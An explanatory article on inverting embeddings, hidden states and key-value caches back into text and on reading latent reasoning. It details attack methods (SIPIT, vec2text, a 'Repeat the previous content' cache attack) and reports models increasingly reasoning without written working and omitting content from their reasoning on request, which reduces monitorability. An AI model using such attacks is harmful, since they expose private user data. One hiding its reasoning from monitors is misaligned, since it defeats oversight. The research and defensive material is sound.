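# Decoding Hidden States, Embeddings and Latent Reasoning Back into Text

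## What the vectors are and what it means to decode them

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and puts out text, but everything in between is arithmetic on vectors, which are lists of numbers. Search systems also store vectors, often one per passage, and answer a query by finding the passages whose vectors are closest to the query's vector. Decoding means turning a vector back into words, either to recover the exact text that someone fed in or to describe what the model has worked out from that text, which may never have existed as words.

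People who guard private data mostly hope that decoding fails. Companies now rent out databases that store other people's vectors. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) points out that the data's owner sends these companies only vectors, not text, so the owner's privacy depends on nobody being able to reverse them. Auditors, who check whether AI systems behave as their developers intend, hope that decoding succeeds, because when a model's output leaves out some of its reasoning, they can look for that reasoning only in its vectors.

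### From a sentence to a next word

Given the sentence "Okafor asked the night nurse to raise the morning dose to 50", a model first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that researchers still use for experiments, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It would probably break a surname like Okafor into pieces, but for simplicity this example treats every word as one token, so the sentence has twelve.

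The model looks up a vector for each token, 768 numbers long in the smallest GPT-2, and passes the twelve vectors through a stack of twelve layers. Each layer works out a correction to each vector and adds it on. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the step as

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector going into layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell(h_\ell)$ is the correction. The vector $h$ at one layer and one token position is the hidden state, or activation.

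Part of each correction comes from attention, which brings in information from other positions. This is how the state at "dose" comes to reflect "raise" and "morning". In models of this type, attention cannot bring in information from later positions, so the state at "nurse" cannot contain anything about the dose. By "50", the state can contain information from the whole sentence.

The last layer passes the final hidden state to the output layer, a table with one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The model takes the dot product of the hidden state with each vector to get a score per token, turns the scores into probabilities and picks a next token, perhaps "milligrams". It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

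Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,257 conveys at most about 15.6 bits, whereas a hidden state of 768 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 12,288 bits. Much of that space may hold nothing useful, so the comparison overstates the difference, but it suggests why a hidden state might contain a good deal of information that never appears in the output text.

### What people want to decode

The vectors come in several kinds, which differ greatly in how many numbers they use to represent a given amount of text. The table gives the counts for the Okafor sentence, using the smallest GPT-2 for everything except the embedding, which comes from a separate model built for search.

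| Object | Numbers | Text they stand for |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 768 to 1,536 in common models | The whole passage, whatever its length |
| Hidden states at one layer | 12 × 768 = 9,216 | One state per token, each also reflecting the tokens before it |
| Key-value cache | 12 × 18,432 = 221,184 | Every token so far, at every layer |
| Memory vector | 768 | As much as its maker trains it to replace |
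| Latent thought | 768 | Possibly none |

An embedding represents a whole passage as a single vector of fixed length. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) attacked embedding models that produce vectors of 768, 1,024 and 1,536 numbers, using test texts of 60 to 80 characters (the Okafor sentence has 60). These vectors have ample capacity for texts that short, but a passage ten times as long gets a vector of the same size.

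The number of hidden states grows with the text, with one per token at each layer. These states are sometimes sent to another machine. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) describes set-ups in which a phone or laptop runs the first layers of a model and sends the resulting states to a server, which runs the remaining layers without receiving the text.

The key-value cache stores the vectors that attention needs from earlier tokens. At every layer, each token has a key, which helps determine how much weight the token gets, and a value, which is the content it passes along. Neither changes once computed, so the model keeps them instead of reprocessing the whole text for each new token. The smallest GPT-2 stores a key and a value of 768 numbers each at each of its 12 layers, or 18,432 numbers per token. Many newer models shrink the cache by sharing keys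 and values between attention heads, but it still holds far more numbers than the text has letters.

To make a memory vector, researchers replace a paragraph in the model's input with a single vector and adjust the vector's numbers until the model behaves as though the paragraph were there. The vector has the same width as the vector for any one token. Only experiments can show how much text it can replace.

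Latent thoughts differ from the other vectors because they aren't made by encoding a sentence, at least not in the way an embedding is. A latent reasoning model does some of its intermediate steps without picking a token, and passes a vector straight to the next step. Researchers have trained a one-billion-parameter version of Llama to do school arithmetic problems this way, with six vectors in place of the written working.

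### Recovering a text and describing a state

Inversion is the recovery of the text from which a vector was computed. Morris and colleagues set it up as a search. An encoder $\phi$ turns a text $x$ into a vector $e = \phi(x)$, and the attacker, holding only $e$, looks for

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_x \cos(\phi(x), e)$$

that is, the text whose own vector points most nearly in the same direction as $e$. (The cosine is 1 when two vectors point exactly the same way.) An attacker who can run the encoder can therefore test any guess without seeing the original: encode the guess and see how close it lands. A researcher studying the attack does hold the original, and can simply compare.

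Searching for the original text is easier with per-token hidden states than with a single embedding. Słowikowski and Majewski explain that the first state depends only on the first token, the second on the first two, and so on, so an attacker can solve for one token at a time. This doesn't work on an embedding, which mixes the whole passage together.

Verbalization is describing in words what a vector represents. Suppose that at "50" the model has computed that the dose is dangerously high, or that the passage comes from a crime novel. Neither is in the sentence, so someone could recover all twelve words from the hidden states without learning whether the model had represented the danger. A description such as "concern about an overdose" sounds like a report of the model's internal state, but anyone could write it after reading the sentence, without access to the model. The description is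 evidence about the model only if it is right about something that can't be inferred from the text alone.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, uses "reader" for any method that turns an activation into text. Some readers are language models. For example, activation oracles answer questions about another model's activations, and natural language autoencoders write a description of an activation and then try to rebuild the activation from it.

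When there is no original text to compare against, a description has to be tested indirectly. One way is to run the model again. To find out whether a hint in the prompt caused a model's answer, Denamganaï reran the model without the hint, and could then check readers' descriptions of the activation against the result. Another way is to change the vector. Suppose a problem begins with a team of three people who recruit five more, and a reader decodes a latent thought as "8". An experimenter can overwrite that vector with one from a similar problem where the subtotal was 9. If the final answer changes to what 9 would give, the original vector very likely carried the subtotal, though the test doesn't show what else it carried.

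### The logit lens

The simplest reader needs no training. The output layer normally sees only the final hidden state, but hidden states at every layer have the same length, so nothing stops anyone from applying it early. This is the logit lens ("logits" are the scores the output layer assigns to tokens). In Denamganaï's notation it is

$$LL_k(h) = \mathrm{top}_k\,(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h))$$

Here $h$ is a hidden state from any layer, norm is the rescaling the model always applies before its output layer, $W_U$ is the output layer's table of token vectors, and $\mathrm{top}_k$ keeps the $k$ tokens with the highest scores. In the layer-by-layer formula above, the lens sets all the remaining corrections to zero.

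In a toy example that ignores the rescaling, a hidden state has two numbers and the vocabulary has three words, with output vectors (2, 1) for "dose", (1, 2) for "shift" and (−1, 1) for "alarm". The text so far is "Okafor asked the night nurse to raise the morning". Halfway through the layers, the state is (0.6, 0.8), so "dose" scores 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0, "shift" scores 2.2 and "alarm" scores 0.2. The lens returns "shift", which is plausible after "morning". By the last layer, the state is (0.8, 0.6), so "dose" scores 2.2 and "shift" scores 2.0, and the model's next word is "dose".

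Real models sometimes behave like this. On a passage that breaks off at "an aut", the largest GPT-2 gives "oreceptor" at an early layer and later settles on "oregressive", making "autoregressive". These outputs are guesses at the next word. The lens rarely returns the input word, so in GPT-2 it is a poor tool for inversion. It is a partial tool for verbalization because it gives only a list of single tokens, all about what comes next, while the vector may hold much other information.

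The logit lens also fails on some models. Belrose and colleagues could get nothing interpretable out of GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21 on a sample passage. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top word at more than half the layers was often just the input token. Even where the output looked sensible, it systematically favoured certain words that the final layer did not. This is partly because layers can encode the same information in different ways, and the output layer fits only the last layer's encoding. Their tuned lens addresses this by learning a small translation for each layer, $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$, and applying the output layer to the result. Its predictions were closer to the model's final ones on every model family tested. However, it still reads next-word predictions, because it is trained to match them.

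### Scoring a reconstruction

Inversion has an original text to compare against, but we still have to decide how to count errors. Suppose an attack on the Okafor sentence returns "Okoye asked the night nurse to raise the morning dose to 500". Ten of the twelve words are right, but the sentence names the wrong person and gives a dose ten times too large.

| Measure | What it counts | Score here |
|---|---|---|
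| Exact match | Share of passages with no error at all | 0 |
| Token accuracy | Share of positions with the right token | 10 of 12, or 83% |
| Token F1 | Overlap between the two sets of distinct tokens, ignoring order | 80 out of 100 |
| BLEU | Overlap in runs of one to four words | 81 out of 100 |

BLEU, a metric from machine translation, measures how many of the reconstruction's words and short runs of words also occur in the original. Here, ten of the twelve single words do, as do nine of the eleven pairs of neighbouring words, eight of the ten triples and seven of the nine runs of four. BLEU multiplies the four fractions and takes the fourth root, which gives 0.81. (It also penalises outputs that are too short, which does not matter here.) The two errors are at the ends of the sentence, where they affect the fewest runs, and would have lowered the score more in the middle. BLEU does not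 take into account how much the errors matter.

BERTScore is even more forgiving. It uses a language model to give each token a vector that depends on its context, then pairs up the tokens of the two texts by how similar their vectors are. Replacing one surname or number with another may lower the score very little. In Elaasar and Lopes's tests on general instructions, the attack on the embedding model GTR-base recovered only 11.1% of the texts exactly, even ignoring capitalization and stray spaces, but the BERTScore for the same set was above 87 out of 100. Elaasar and Lopes caution that such scores do not measure the recovery of names, numbers or other sensitive details, which they did not test separately.

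The problem also arises in actual attacks. From the embedding of a clinical note about one "Rhona Arntson", the attack by Morris and colleagues produced "Rhona Arpson" and correctly recovered that an infant remained intubated. Someone who stole the embedding might well be able to work out the real name from that. Exact match, the strictest measure, would record a failure, so it can understate a leak, whereas lenient measures overstate accuracy. The choice of measure depends on the harm. If the harm is exposing patients' names, a suitable measure is the number of names recovered.

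### Why auditors want to read vectors

Most capable models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and reading this text is one of the main ways to see what a model is doing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitors that read the chain of thought did far better than monitors that saw only a model's actions and final outputs.

That window seems to be getting smaller. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests new models before release, reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without written reasoning. According to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems with no written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared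 with a limit of about 6 minutes for the models tested before it. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* separately used a broader set of tasks and estimated that the length of task the model completes half the time is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The full range is wide, from 8 minutes to an hour, because the model had nearly reached the limit of what the test could measure. The same group's earlier median forecast was that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

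A standard model can do a limited amount of reasoning without writing it down, because each token passes through a fixed number of layers. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through tokens that the model writes and then reads back. Latent reasoning removes that constraint by letting the model carry a vector forward, without writing any text, for as many steps as its designers allow. An auditor of such a model would have the final answer, the actions and the vectors to work with.

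## Theory: whether every text leaves a unique hidden state

A stolen hidden state can identify a prompt only if no other prompt produces the same state. Many researchers assumed that different prompts could produce the same state, because several components of a language model discard information. For example, the rescaling step inside each layer gives almost exactly the same output for a vector and twice that vector.

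Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that for standard models the assumption is wrong. Take two different prompts $s$ and $s'$, and let $r(s;\theta_T)$ be the final-layer state at the last token of $s$, in a model whose weights after $T$ training steps are $\theta_T$. If the weights started out random, then with probability one

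$$s \neq s' \implies r(s;\theta_T) \neq r(s';\theta_T)$$

A map that never sends two different inputs to the same output is called injective. Two different prompts that shared a hidden state would be a collision.

The theorem is compatible with components that discard information, because prompts are made of tokens. GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the number of possible prompts is enormous but finite, while the space of states is continuous. A component may give the same output for a vector and for twice that vector, but this loses no information about the prompt if no two prompts produce such a pair.

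### Why a collision has probability zero

Suppose a toy model has a single weight $\theta$, and one prompt produces the state $\theta^2$ while another produces $\theta + 2$. The two states are equal only when $\theta^2 = \theta + 2$, which means that $\theta$ is 2 or −1. If we draw $\theta$ at random from a continuous range, the probability of drawing either number is zero.

Nikolaou and colleagues extend this argument to a whole network. They start by showing that each state is a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning that near any point it equals its own Taylor series. Sums, products, exponentials and the usual smooth activation functions all have this property, and so does anything built by combining them. The squared distance between the two prompts' states,

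$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

is therefore real-analytic too. A known theorem says that such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which is a set with no volume, like two points on a line or a curve on a sheet of paper.

To rule out "zero everywhere", the proof needs only one choice of weights that separates the two prompts. If the prompts differ in their last token, the proof uses weights that switch off the layers' corrections, so the last state is that token's vector plus a vector for its position. If the prompts differ earlier, the proof uses weights that make one attention head copy information from the first position where they differ. The weights that cause a collision therefore form a set of measure zero, which random initial weights avoid with probability one. Since there are finitely many pairs of prompts, this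 holds for all of them at once.

Training can push the weights into a collision only from exceptional starting values. Gradient descent, the standard training method, replaces $\theta$ with $\theta - \eta\nabla L(\theta)$, where $L$ is the training loss and $\eta$ is the step size. Suppose that in the toy model each step multiplies $\theta$ by 0.9. Then only 2.222... moves to 2 in one step, and only one value moves to 2.222..., so after any finite number of steps the starting values that end in a collision are still isolated points. The full proof shows that a gradient step can stretch and bend the space of weights but cannot turn a region with volume into a set with zero volume.

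Rounding can. A step that rounded $\theta$ to the nearest whole number would send every value between 1.5 and 2.5 to exactly 2.

The theorem covers models in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, as in GPT-2, with a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length and smooth activation functions. Nikolaou and colleagues looked up 18 models, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and all of them use activation functions that qualify. They also describe how to build a model with collisions, where different prompts produce identical states. One way is to give two tokens exactly the same vector, so that swapping one for the other doesn't change the state. Giving two positions the same position vector can also cause collisions if the other weights are tuned to hide the order of the tokens. Neither happens by chance when the weights start out random.

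A more serious gap lies between the mathematics and real training. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to every layer and to other smooth training methods, such as the widely used Adam, but excludes clipping of weights or gradients and low-precision updates, all of which are common. Computers also store weights with finite precision, so the possible weights form a grid, and "probability zero" no longer has its literal meaning. The theorem gives good reason to expect collisions to be rare in real models, but whether they occur is an empirical question.

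### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two other large text collections and Python code, and compared the last-token states of every pair of prompts, about 5 billion pairs. They counted two states as a collision if they were less than one millionth apart, and found no collisions in any layer of any model they tested, including GPT-2, Gemma 3, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the Llama model, the two closest states were 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 apart at the last.

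They then took the ten prompts whose states were closest together, added every token in the vocabulary to the end of each, and compared the results. For Gemma-3-1B this comes to about 34 billion pairs per prompt, or 343 billion in total, again with no collision. (They give the same total for GPT-2 Small, but its vocabulary is a fifth as large and should yield about 13 billion.)

These are large numbers, but GPT-2 has about $10^{94}$ possible prompts of just 20 tokens. The searches show that collisions are not common among ordinary texts, but cannot show that none exist. The second search is more demanding because it targets the cases where a collision seemed most likely, although it varies only the last token. When Nikolaou and colleagues inspected the closest pairs in Llama and Mistral, they mostly found the same piece of code with and without extra blank lines at the end.

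### Recovering a prompt one token at a time

An attacker who has the model's weights and the state at every position can recover the text by testing far fewer than all $10^{94}$ possible prompts, because each state depends only on the tokens up to that point. Without that shortcut, uniqueness would be of little use to the attacker. Nikolaou and colleagues turned this shortcut into an algorithm called SIPIT.

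Suppose the vocabulary has three words, "dose", "shift" and "alarm", and the attacker has stolen two states, (0.2, 0.7) and (−0.3, 0.6). The attacker runs the model on each word, keeps the one whose state matches the first stolen state, and then tries each word after it to match the second.

| Text the attacker tries | State at its last word | Stolen state | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| dose | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.7) | No |
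| shift | (0.2, 0.7) | (0.2, 0.7) | Yes |
| alarm | (−0.5, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.7) | No |
| shift dose | (0.7, 0.5) | (−0.3, 0.6) | No |
| shift shift | (0.1, 0.9) | (−0.3, 0.6) | No |
| shift alarm | (−0.3, 0.6) | (−0.3, 0.6) | Yes |

The prompt was "shift alarm". With a 20-token prompt and GPT-2's vocabulary, this procedure needs at most about a million tests.

SIPIT usually needs to try far fewer tokens because it uses the stolen state to choose their order instead of picking them at random. It treats the unknown token's input vector as adjustable numbers, works out which change would bring the resulting state closer to the stolen one, and tests the real tokens nearest to the adjusted vector first.

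On GPT-2 Small, SIPIT recovered every token of 100 20-token prompts, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took 65 minutes. HardPrompts, an older gradient-based method that Nikolaou and colleagues adapted to the task, took 102 minutes and recovered nothing. Ten of the 100 prompts were random strings of tokens, and in a further test SIPIT recovered 50 random strings of 100 tokens each. Knowing English would not help anyone guess random strings, so the information must have come from the hidden states.

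Słowikowski and Majewski used a slower method that makes the search easier to study. It adjusts the input vector repeatedly until the state matches as closely as possible, and only then chooses a real token from those nearby. With up to 1,000 adjustments and 2,000 candidate tokens per position, it recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly. With 2,000 adjustments and 10,000 candidates, it recovered 97.5%. On a shared set of 100 prompts, the wider search recovered 96 at 31 seconds per token, while SIPIT recovered all 100 at 0.65 seconds per token. The states therefore held enough information to identify every prompt in the set, and the four misses were failures of the search.

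Most errors were in very common tokens such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Their input vectors lie close together, so a small inaccuracy is enough to select the wrong one. Names, digits and technical terms have more isolated vectors and were rarely recovered incorrectly. In the sentence about Okafor, such an attack would be more likely to get "the" wrong than the surname or the dose.

The attacker can also tell when a recovery has failed without having the original text. Słowikowski and Majewski feed each chosen token back through the model and measure how far the resulting state is from the stolen one. For correct recoveries, the total error stays around $10^{-11}$. After one wrong token, the error jumps and keeps growing because every later guess builds on the mistake. By the tenth token, the errors for correct and failed recoveries differ by about ten orders of magnitude.

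### How much rounding a state can survive

The stolen state may not match any candidate exactly, because someone has rounded it or added noise. In the table above, the two closest candidates at the second position are "shift shift" at (0.1, 0.9) and "shift alarm" at (−0.3, 0.6), which are 0.5 apart. SIPIT is certain to recover the right candidate there if the error is less than half this gap, or 0.25. With an error of 0.2, the stolen state is still at least 0.3 from every wrong candidate. But if the right candidate is "shift alarm" and the error is 0.3 towards "shift shift", the stolen state is only 0.2 from "shift shift", so the attacker picks the wrong one.

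Developers often round a model's weights to save memory. Nikolaou and colleagues tested SIPIT on versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights, and SIPIT recovered all 50 of the ten-token prompts they used. It took about two minutes on average for Mistral and nine for Llama, whose vocabulary is four times as large. In the collision search, 4-bit weights increased the smallest distance between final-layer states, from 1.27 to 2.28 in Llama.

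This is less surprising than it sounds, because rounding the weights produces a slightly different model whose states can still take finely graded values. Rounding the states themselves is a stricter test, which von Strauss ran on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with prompts from a pool of 100,000 texts. No prompts collided at 8 bits per number, but 1,713 pairs did at 4 bits, which allow only 16 levels. Most of these collisions were in the deeper layers.

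A short calculation explains the difference. If each of a state's $d$ numbers is rounded to a multiple of $\delta$, the state moves by at most $\sqrt{d}\,\delta/2$. Two states that are at least $m$ apart therefore cannot collide if

$$\delta < \frac{m}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Each of Llama's hidden states has 4,096 numbers, so two states 0.64 apart can stay distinct when those numbers are rounded in steps of just under 0.01. The steps in 4-bit quantization are 17 times as large as those in 8-bit.

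The 4-bit result probably overstates the danger of collisions. Von Strauss used one rounding step size per layer, set by the largest number in any state, so a few extreme values made the rounding coarse for everything else. The count also covers only last-token states. An attacker with the states at every position could often use an earlier one to tell two colliding prompts apart.

A separate concern is that hidden states may be less well separated for long prompts. Von Strauss divided the distance between two states by the number of tokens in which their prompts differ, and found that for the hardest pairs this ratio tends to shrink as prompts grow from 16 to 512 tokens. Part of the decline occurs because unrelated texts differ at almost every position, so longer texts give a lower ratio even if their states stay equally far apart. The distance between nearest neighbours, adjusted for the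 overall size of the states, was fairly stable across lengths. Nikolaou and colleagues similarly found that in GPT-2 the smallest distance between states rises over short lengths and then levels off.

*Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) gives a stronger reason for concern. It proves that when a sequence's last token is repeated, the change in the final state shrinks toward zero as the sequence grows, provided that information about position fades with distance. This doesn't contradict the injectivity theorem, because the two states never become exactly equal, but the difference eventually becomes too small for a computer to store. Barbero and colleagues also gave Google's Gemini 1.5 a row of ones ending in a zero and asked for the last digit. At about 300 digits, it started to answer "one".

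A counting argument proves that collisions exist on real hardware. In the smallest GPT-2, each state has 12,288 bits and each token has about 15.6. From about 790 tokens onwards, there are more possible prompts than possible states, so some prompts must share a state. Almost all of these prompts are gibberish, so the theorem can fail on a real machine without making much difference to an attacker who wants to recover ordinary text.

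### Reading the key-value cache

Attackers may find it easier to obtain a key-value cache than hidden states, because servers store the cache and move it between machines. Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) say in *Shadow in the Cache* that the cache is almost always unencrypted, because encrypting so much data would slow the service. They tried three ways of recovering 1,000 real chatbot inputs from it.

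The first attack reverses a matrix multiplication. In the first layer, a model computes each token's key and value by multiplying the token's rescaled vector by fixed matrices. If a matrix has an inverse, the attacker can undo the multiplication and look up the token. This worked almost perfectly on the first layer of LLaMA-7B. It fails in deeper layers, where undoing the multiplication gives only a hidden state that already mixes several tokens. It also fails on most newer models, whose keys and values are too small for the matrices to have inverses.

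The second method works much like SIPIT. The attacker runs a copy of the model on candidate tokens, starting with those the model assigns the highest probability, and accepts one when its cache entry is much closer to the stolen entry than the other candidates' entries are. After Luo and colleagues tuned the acceptance threshold on known inputs, this method recovered nearly all of the input from a single layer, whether first, middle or last. They report text similarity rather than exact match, and the score for words recovered in the right order was at least 0.977 out of 1 on all five models where the attacker had the right weights.

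Having the right weights turned out to be essential. The table shows BERTScore, where 1 means that the texts match, for three situations.

| Model that produced the cache | Attacker's model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | The same | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| A fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | The original Llama-3.1-8B | 0.894 | 0.258 | 0.762 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-7B | 0.075 | 0.062 | 0.060 |

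Luo and colleagues describe the attack on the fine-tuned model as highly effective, which is true at the first layer but not at the middle one. Slightly wrong weights act like noise because they shift every candidate's entry from where it should be, and one wrong token then spoils the comparisons for all later tokens. A company that fine-tunes a public model and keeps the new weights secret therefore gets some protection, but not much if the attacker can choose the layer.

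In the third method, which involves no matching, Luo and colleagues loaded the stolen cache into the model and added the instruction "Repeat the previous content." The average BERTScore was only 0.58, but the output often revealed what the conversation was about.

Other attacks work on hidden states from the middle of a model. The attack in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) adjusts input vectors until they reproduce the stolen states, and the paper reports nearly full recovery of long medical and coding prompts from models such as Llama 3. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) reports a token F1 of 86.88 out of 100 for a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens. That would expose most of the patient's story, though the score doesn't distinguish errors in words like "the" from errors in the doses.

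Luo and colleagues also built a defence, KV-Cloak, which multiplies blocks of the cache by secret matrices and shuffles the order of the tokens within each block. The server has the matrices and can undo the multiplication, so the model's accuracy hardly changes, and in most tests the delay was under 1%. With this defence in place, all three attacks produced only noise. Anyone with the secret matrices can still recover the whole prompt from the scrambled cache, so data can be unique to a text and still be unreadable to an attacker.

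### Inverting a single final state

Under the theorem, the last token's state alone identifies the whole prompt, but SIPIT requires the state at every position. Nikolaou and colleagues say that recovering a prompt from only the final state is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

Recovering the text is difficult because the attacker can no longer check one token at a time. Confirming that the first word is "Okafor" would require knowing all the words after it, because the only available state depends on all of them. Similarly, the product of two large primes determines both of them, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find them. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) finds that little of a text can be recovered from a single vector in practice, and it counts a model as invertible only if someone can actually find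 the inverse.

In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) met the same obstacle when they tried to recover a prompt from a model's output. They told a model to love a certain animal, such as cats, and had it write sequences of numbers. They proved that, under mild conditions and with unlimited data, no other prompt would explain the numbers as well as the original. They could not search all prompts for it, so they used an approximate method, which produced a prompt that named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. Seven standard search methods never produced one. The recovered prompts were worded differently from the originals, but someone who wants to know what influenced the model only needs to know the animal.

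The theorem also has little bearing on many of the embeddings that companies store. Some embedding models let each token attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, and Słowikowski and Majewski point out that the proof doesn't cover these models. Researchers have to find out by experiment how much text an attacker can recover from an embedding.

### Vectors that no prompt produces

The guarantees so far apply only to hidden states produced by prompts. A finite set of prompts produces a finite set of states, which are isolated points in a continuous space. A vector elsewhere in that space may not correspond to any text.

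Researchers can steer a model by adding a vector to its hidden states to change its behaviour, for example to stop it refusing requests. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) used the same kind of argument as Nikolaou and colleagues to prove that a steered state almost surely equals no state that a prompt can produce. Someone could choose the vector to match a prompt's state exactly at one token, but the two states would almost surely differ at the next. When they ran SIPIT on steered states from real models, it found no match. Prompting the model with the nearest tokens did not reproduce the steered behaviour.

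They did not test latent reasoning, but it raises the same problem. A latent thought replaces a token's vector in the model's input and can lie anywhere in the space, while the vocabulary supplies only a fixed set of points. There may therefore be no sentence that would have put the model in the same state. The thought may still have a meaning we can describe. If it carries the subtotal 8, for example, we can easily put that into words, even if no text produces exactly that vector.

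Injectivity holds for text because text is made of discrete tokens, and the proof cannot be extended to arbitrary input vectors. Two latent thoughts of 768 numbers each contain 1,536 independent numbers, and any continuous function that maps them to one state of 768 numbers must give some different inputs the same state.

### What the prompt leaves out

An attacker's whole aim is to recover the prompt. An auditor usually has the prompt already and can use the model's weights to compute every hidden state from it, so inversion would only return the text the auditor started with.

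Nikolaou and colleagues nevertheless see a benefit for interpretability, the study of how models work internally. They argue that if a method fails to find some fact about the input in a state, the cause cannot be missing information. This is right in the idealised setting, but the guarantee is weak because a state can contain information that the model cannot use. In Barbero and colleagues' mathematics, two long sequences always have different final states, but the model must give both the same answer once the difference is too small for the computer to store.

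Prompts with no important difference can also produce different states. Nikolaou and colleagues gave models pairs of translation or arithmetic prompts that differed only in a separator, such as an arrow in one and a colon in the other. Both prompts in a pair had the same correct answer, but their states were clearly distinct in all of the roughly 140,000 pairs. A difference between two states is therefore weak evidence that the model is doing anything different.

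The theorem holds even before training starts. A network with random weights cannot produce a sensible sentence, but it still gives the Okafor sentence a unique state, and someone with its weights and all twelve states could recover every word. But the network has learned nothing about medicine, so those states do not encode whether the dose is dangerous.

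## Reconstruction experiments on stored text embeddings

Someone who steals an embedding can't recover the text one token at a time, as an attacker with hidden states can. In 2020, Song and Raghunathan trained a model to predict which words a text contained from its embedding, and it recovered more than half of them, but not their order. They also inferred attributes of a text, such as its author. In 2023, Li, Xu and Song built GEIA, which feeds the embedding to a small language model in place of the first token and trains that model to write out the original sentence. The output was fluent and close in meaning to the original, but mostly worded differently.

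Morris and colleagues tried both methods on 32-token passages from Wikipedia. Neither method recovered any passage exactly. Each scored about 50 out of 100 on token F1 and at most 1 on BLEU, so they recovered around half the words and almost none of the phrases.

### Guessing and correcting

Morris and colleagues did much better with their own method, vec2text, which uses two language models of about 235 million parameters each, an inverter and a corrector. The inverter takes the stolen embedding and generates a first guess at the text. The attacker then runs the guess through the embedding model. The corrector takes the guess, its embedding, the stolen embedding and the difference between the two embeddings, and generates a revised text. The attacker repeats the embedding and correction steps for up to 50 rounds.

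The corrector uses the difference between the target embedding and the guess's embedding to revise the guess. Suppose the guess for the Okafor sentence has "day nurse" where the original has "night nurse". In a toy embedding with two numbers, the guess is at (0.6, 0.8) and the target is at (0.8, 0.6), so the difference is (0.2, −0.2). Those numbers mean nothing to a person, but the corrector has trained on millions of wrong guesses, each with its difference and the right answer, and can learn which changes of wording tend to move an embedding in that direction.

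To produce this training data, Morris and colleagues embedded 5 million Wikipedia passages, used the inverter to guess each passage from its embedding, and embedded the guesses. They then trained the corrector to output the original passages. An attacker can do all of this without the embedding model's weights by sending in text and getting vectors back, as any customer of a commercial embedding service can.

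One of their test passages is a one-sentence biography of the glass artist Nabo Gass. The table shows how the details changed, counting the inverter's guess as round 1.

| Text | Date of birth | Birthplace | Occupation | Cosine with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | artist | 0.85 |
| Round 2 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
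| Round 3 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| Round 4 | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | 1.00 |
| Original | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | |

The name was right from the start, and the last round only added a comma. Rounds 2 and 3 have the same cosine similarity to two decimal places, even though round 2 has the wrong birthday and town. These details matter a great deal for identifying a person, but they barely change the embedding.

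Most of vec2text's success comes from embedding each new guess. Morris and colleagues trained a second version of the corrector that revised the text without receiving the embedding of its latest guess. After 50 rounds, it recovered 4.2% of passages exactly, compared with 52.0% for the full version.

The first guess hardly affects the result. The corrector recovered 50.0% of passages within 20 rounds when it started from random tokens, compared with 51.6% when it started from the inverter's guess. Starting from an unrelated sentence about a motorcycle worked just as well. Neither replacement contained information about the passages, so the corrector must have recovered the details from the embedding.

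### What lies behind the 92%

People usually quote vec2text's exact recovery of 92% of passages, which came from its most favourable test. The passages were 32 tokens long and came from Wikipedia, like the training data. The embedding model was GTR-base, an open model from 2021. In each of 50 rounds, the corrector proposed eight revisions of each of eight candidate texts, and the attacker kept the eight whose embeddings were closest to the target. The exact-match rate was 40.6% when the attacker kept only one candidate, and none of the inverter's first guesses were exactly right.

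Recovery rates were lower under other conditions. With OpenAI's commercial model text-embedding-ada-002, vec2text recovered 60.9% of 32-token web passages, but only 8.0% of passages that averaged 81 tokens. The attack also worked on kinds of text it had not been trained on. It recovered 66% of short questions from Quora and 26% of 32-token clinical notes in the test that produced "Rhona Arpson".

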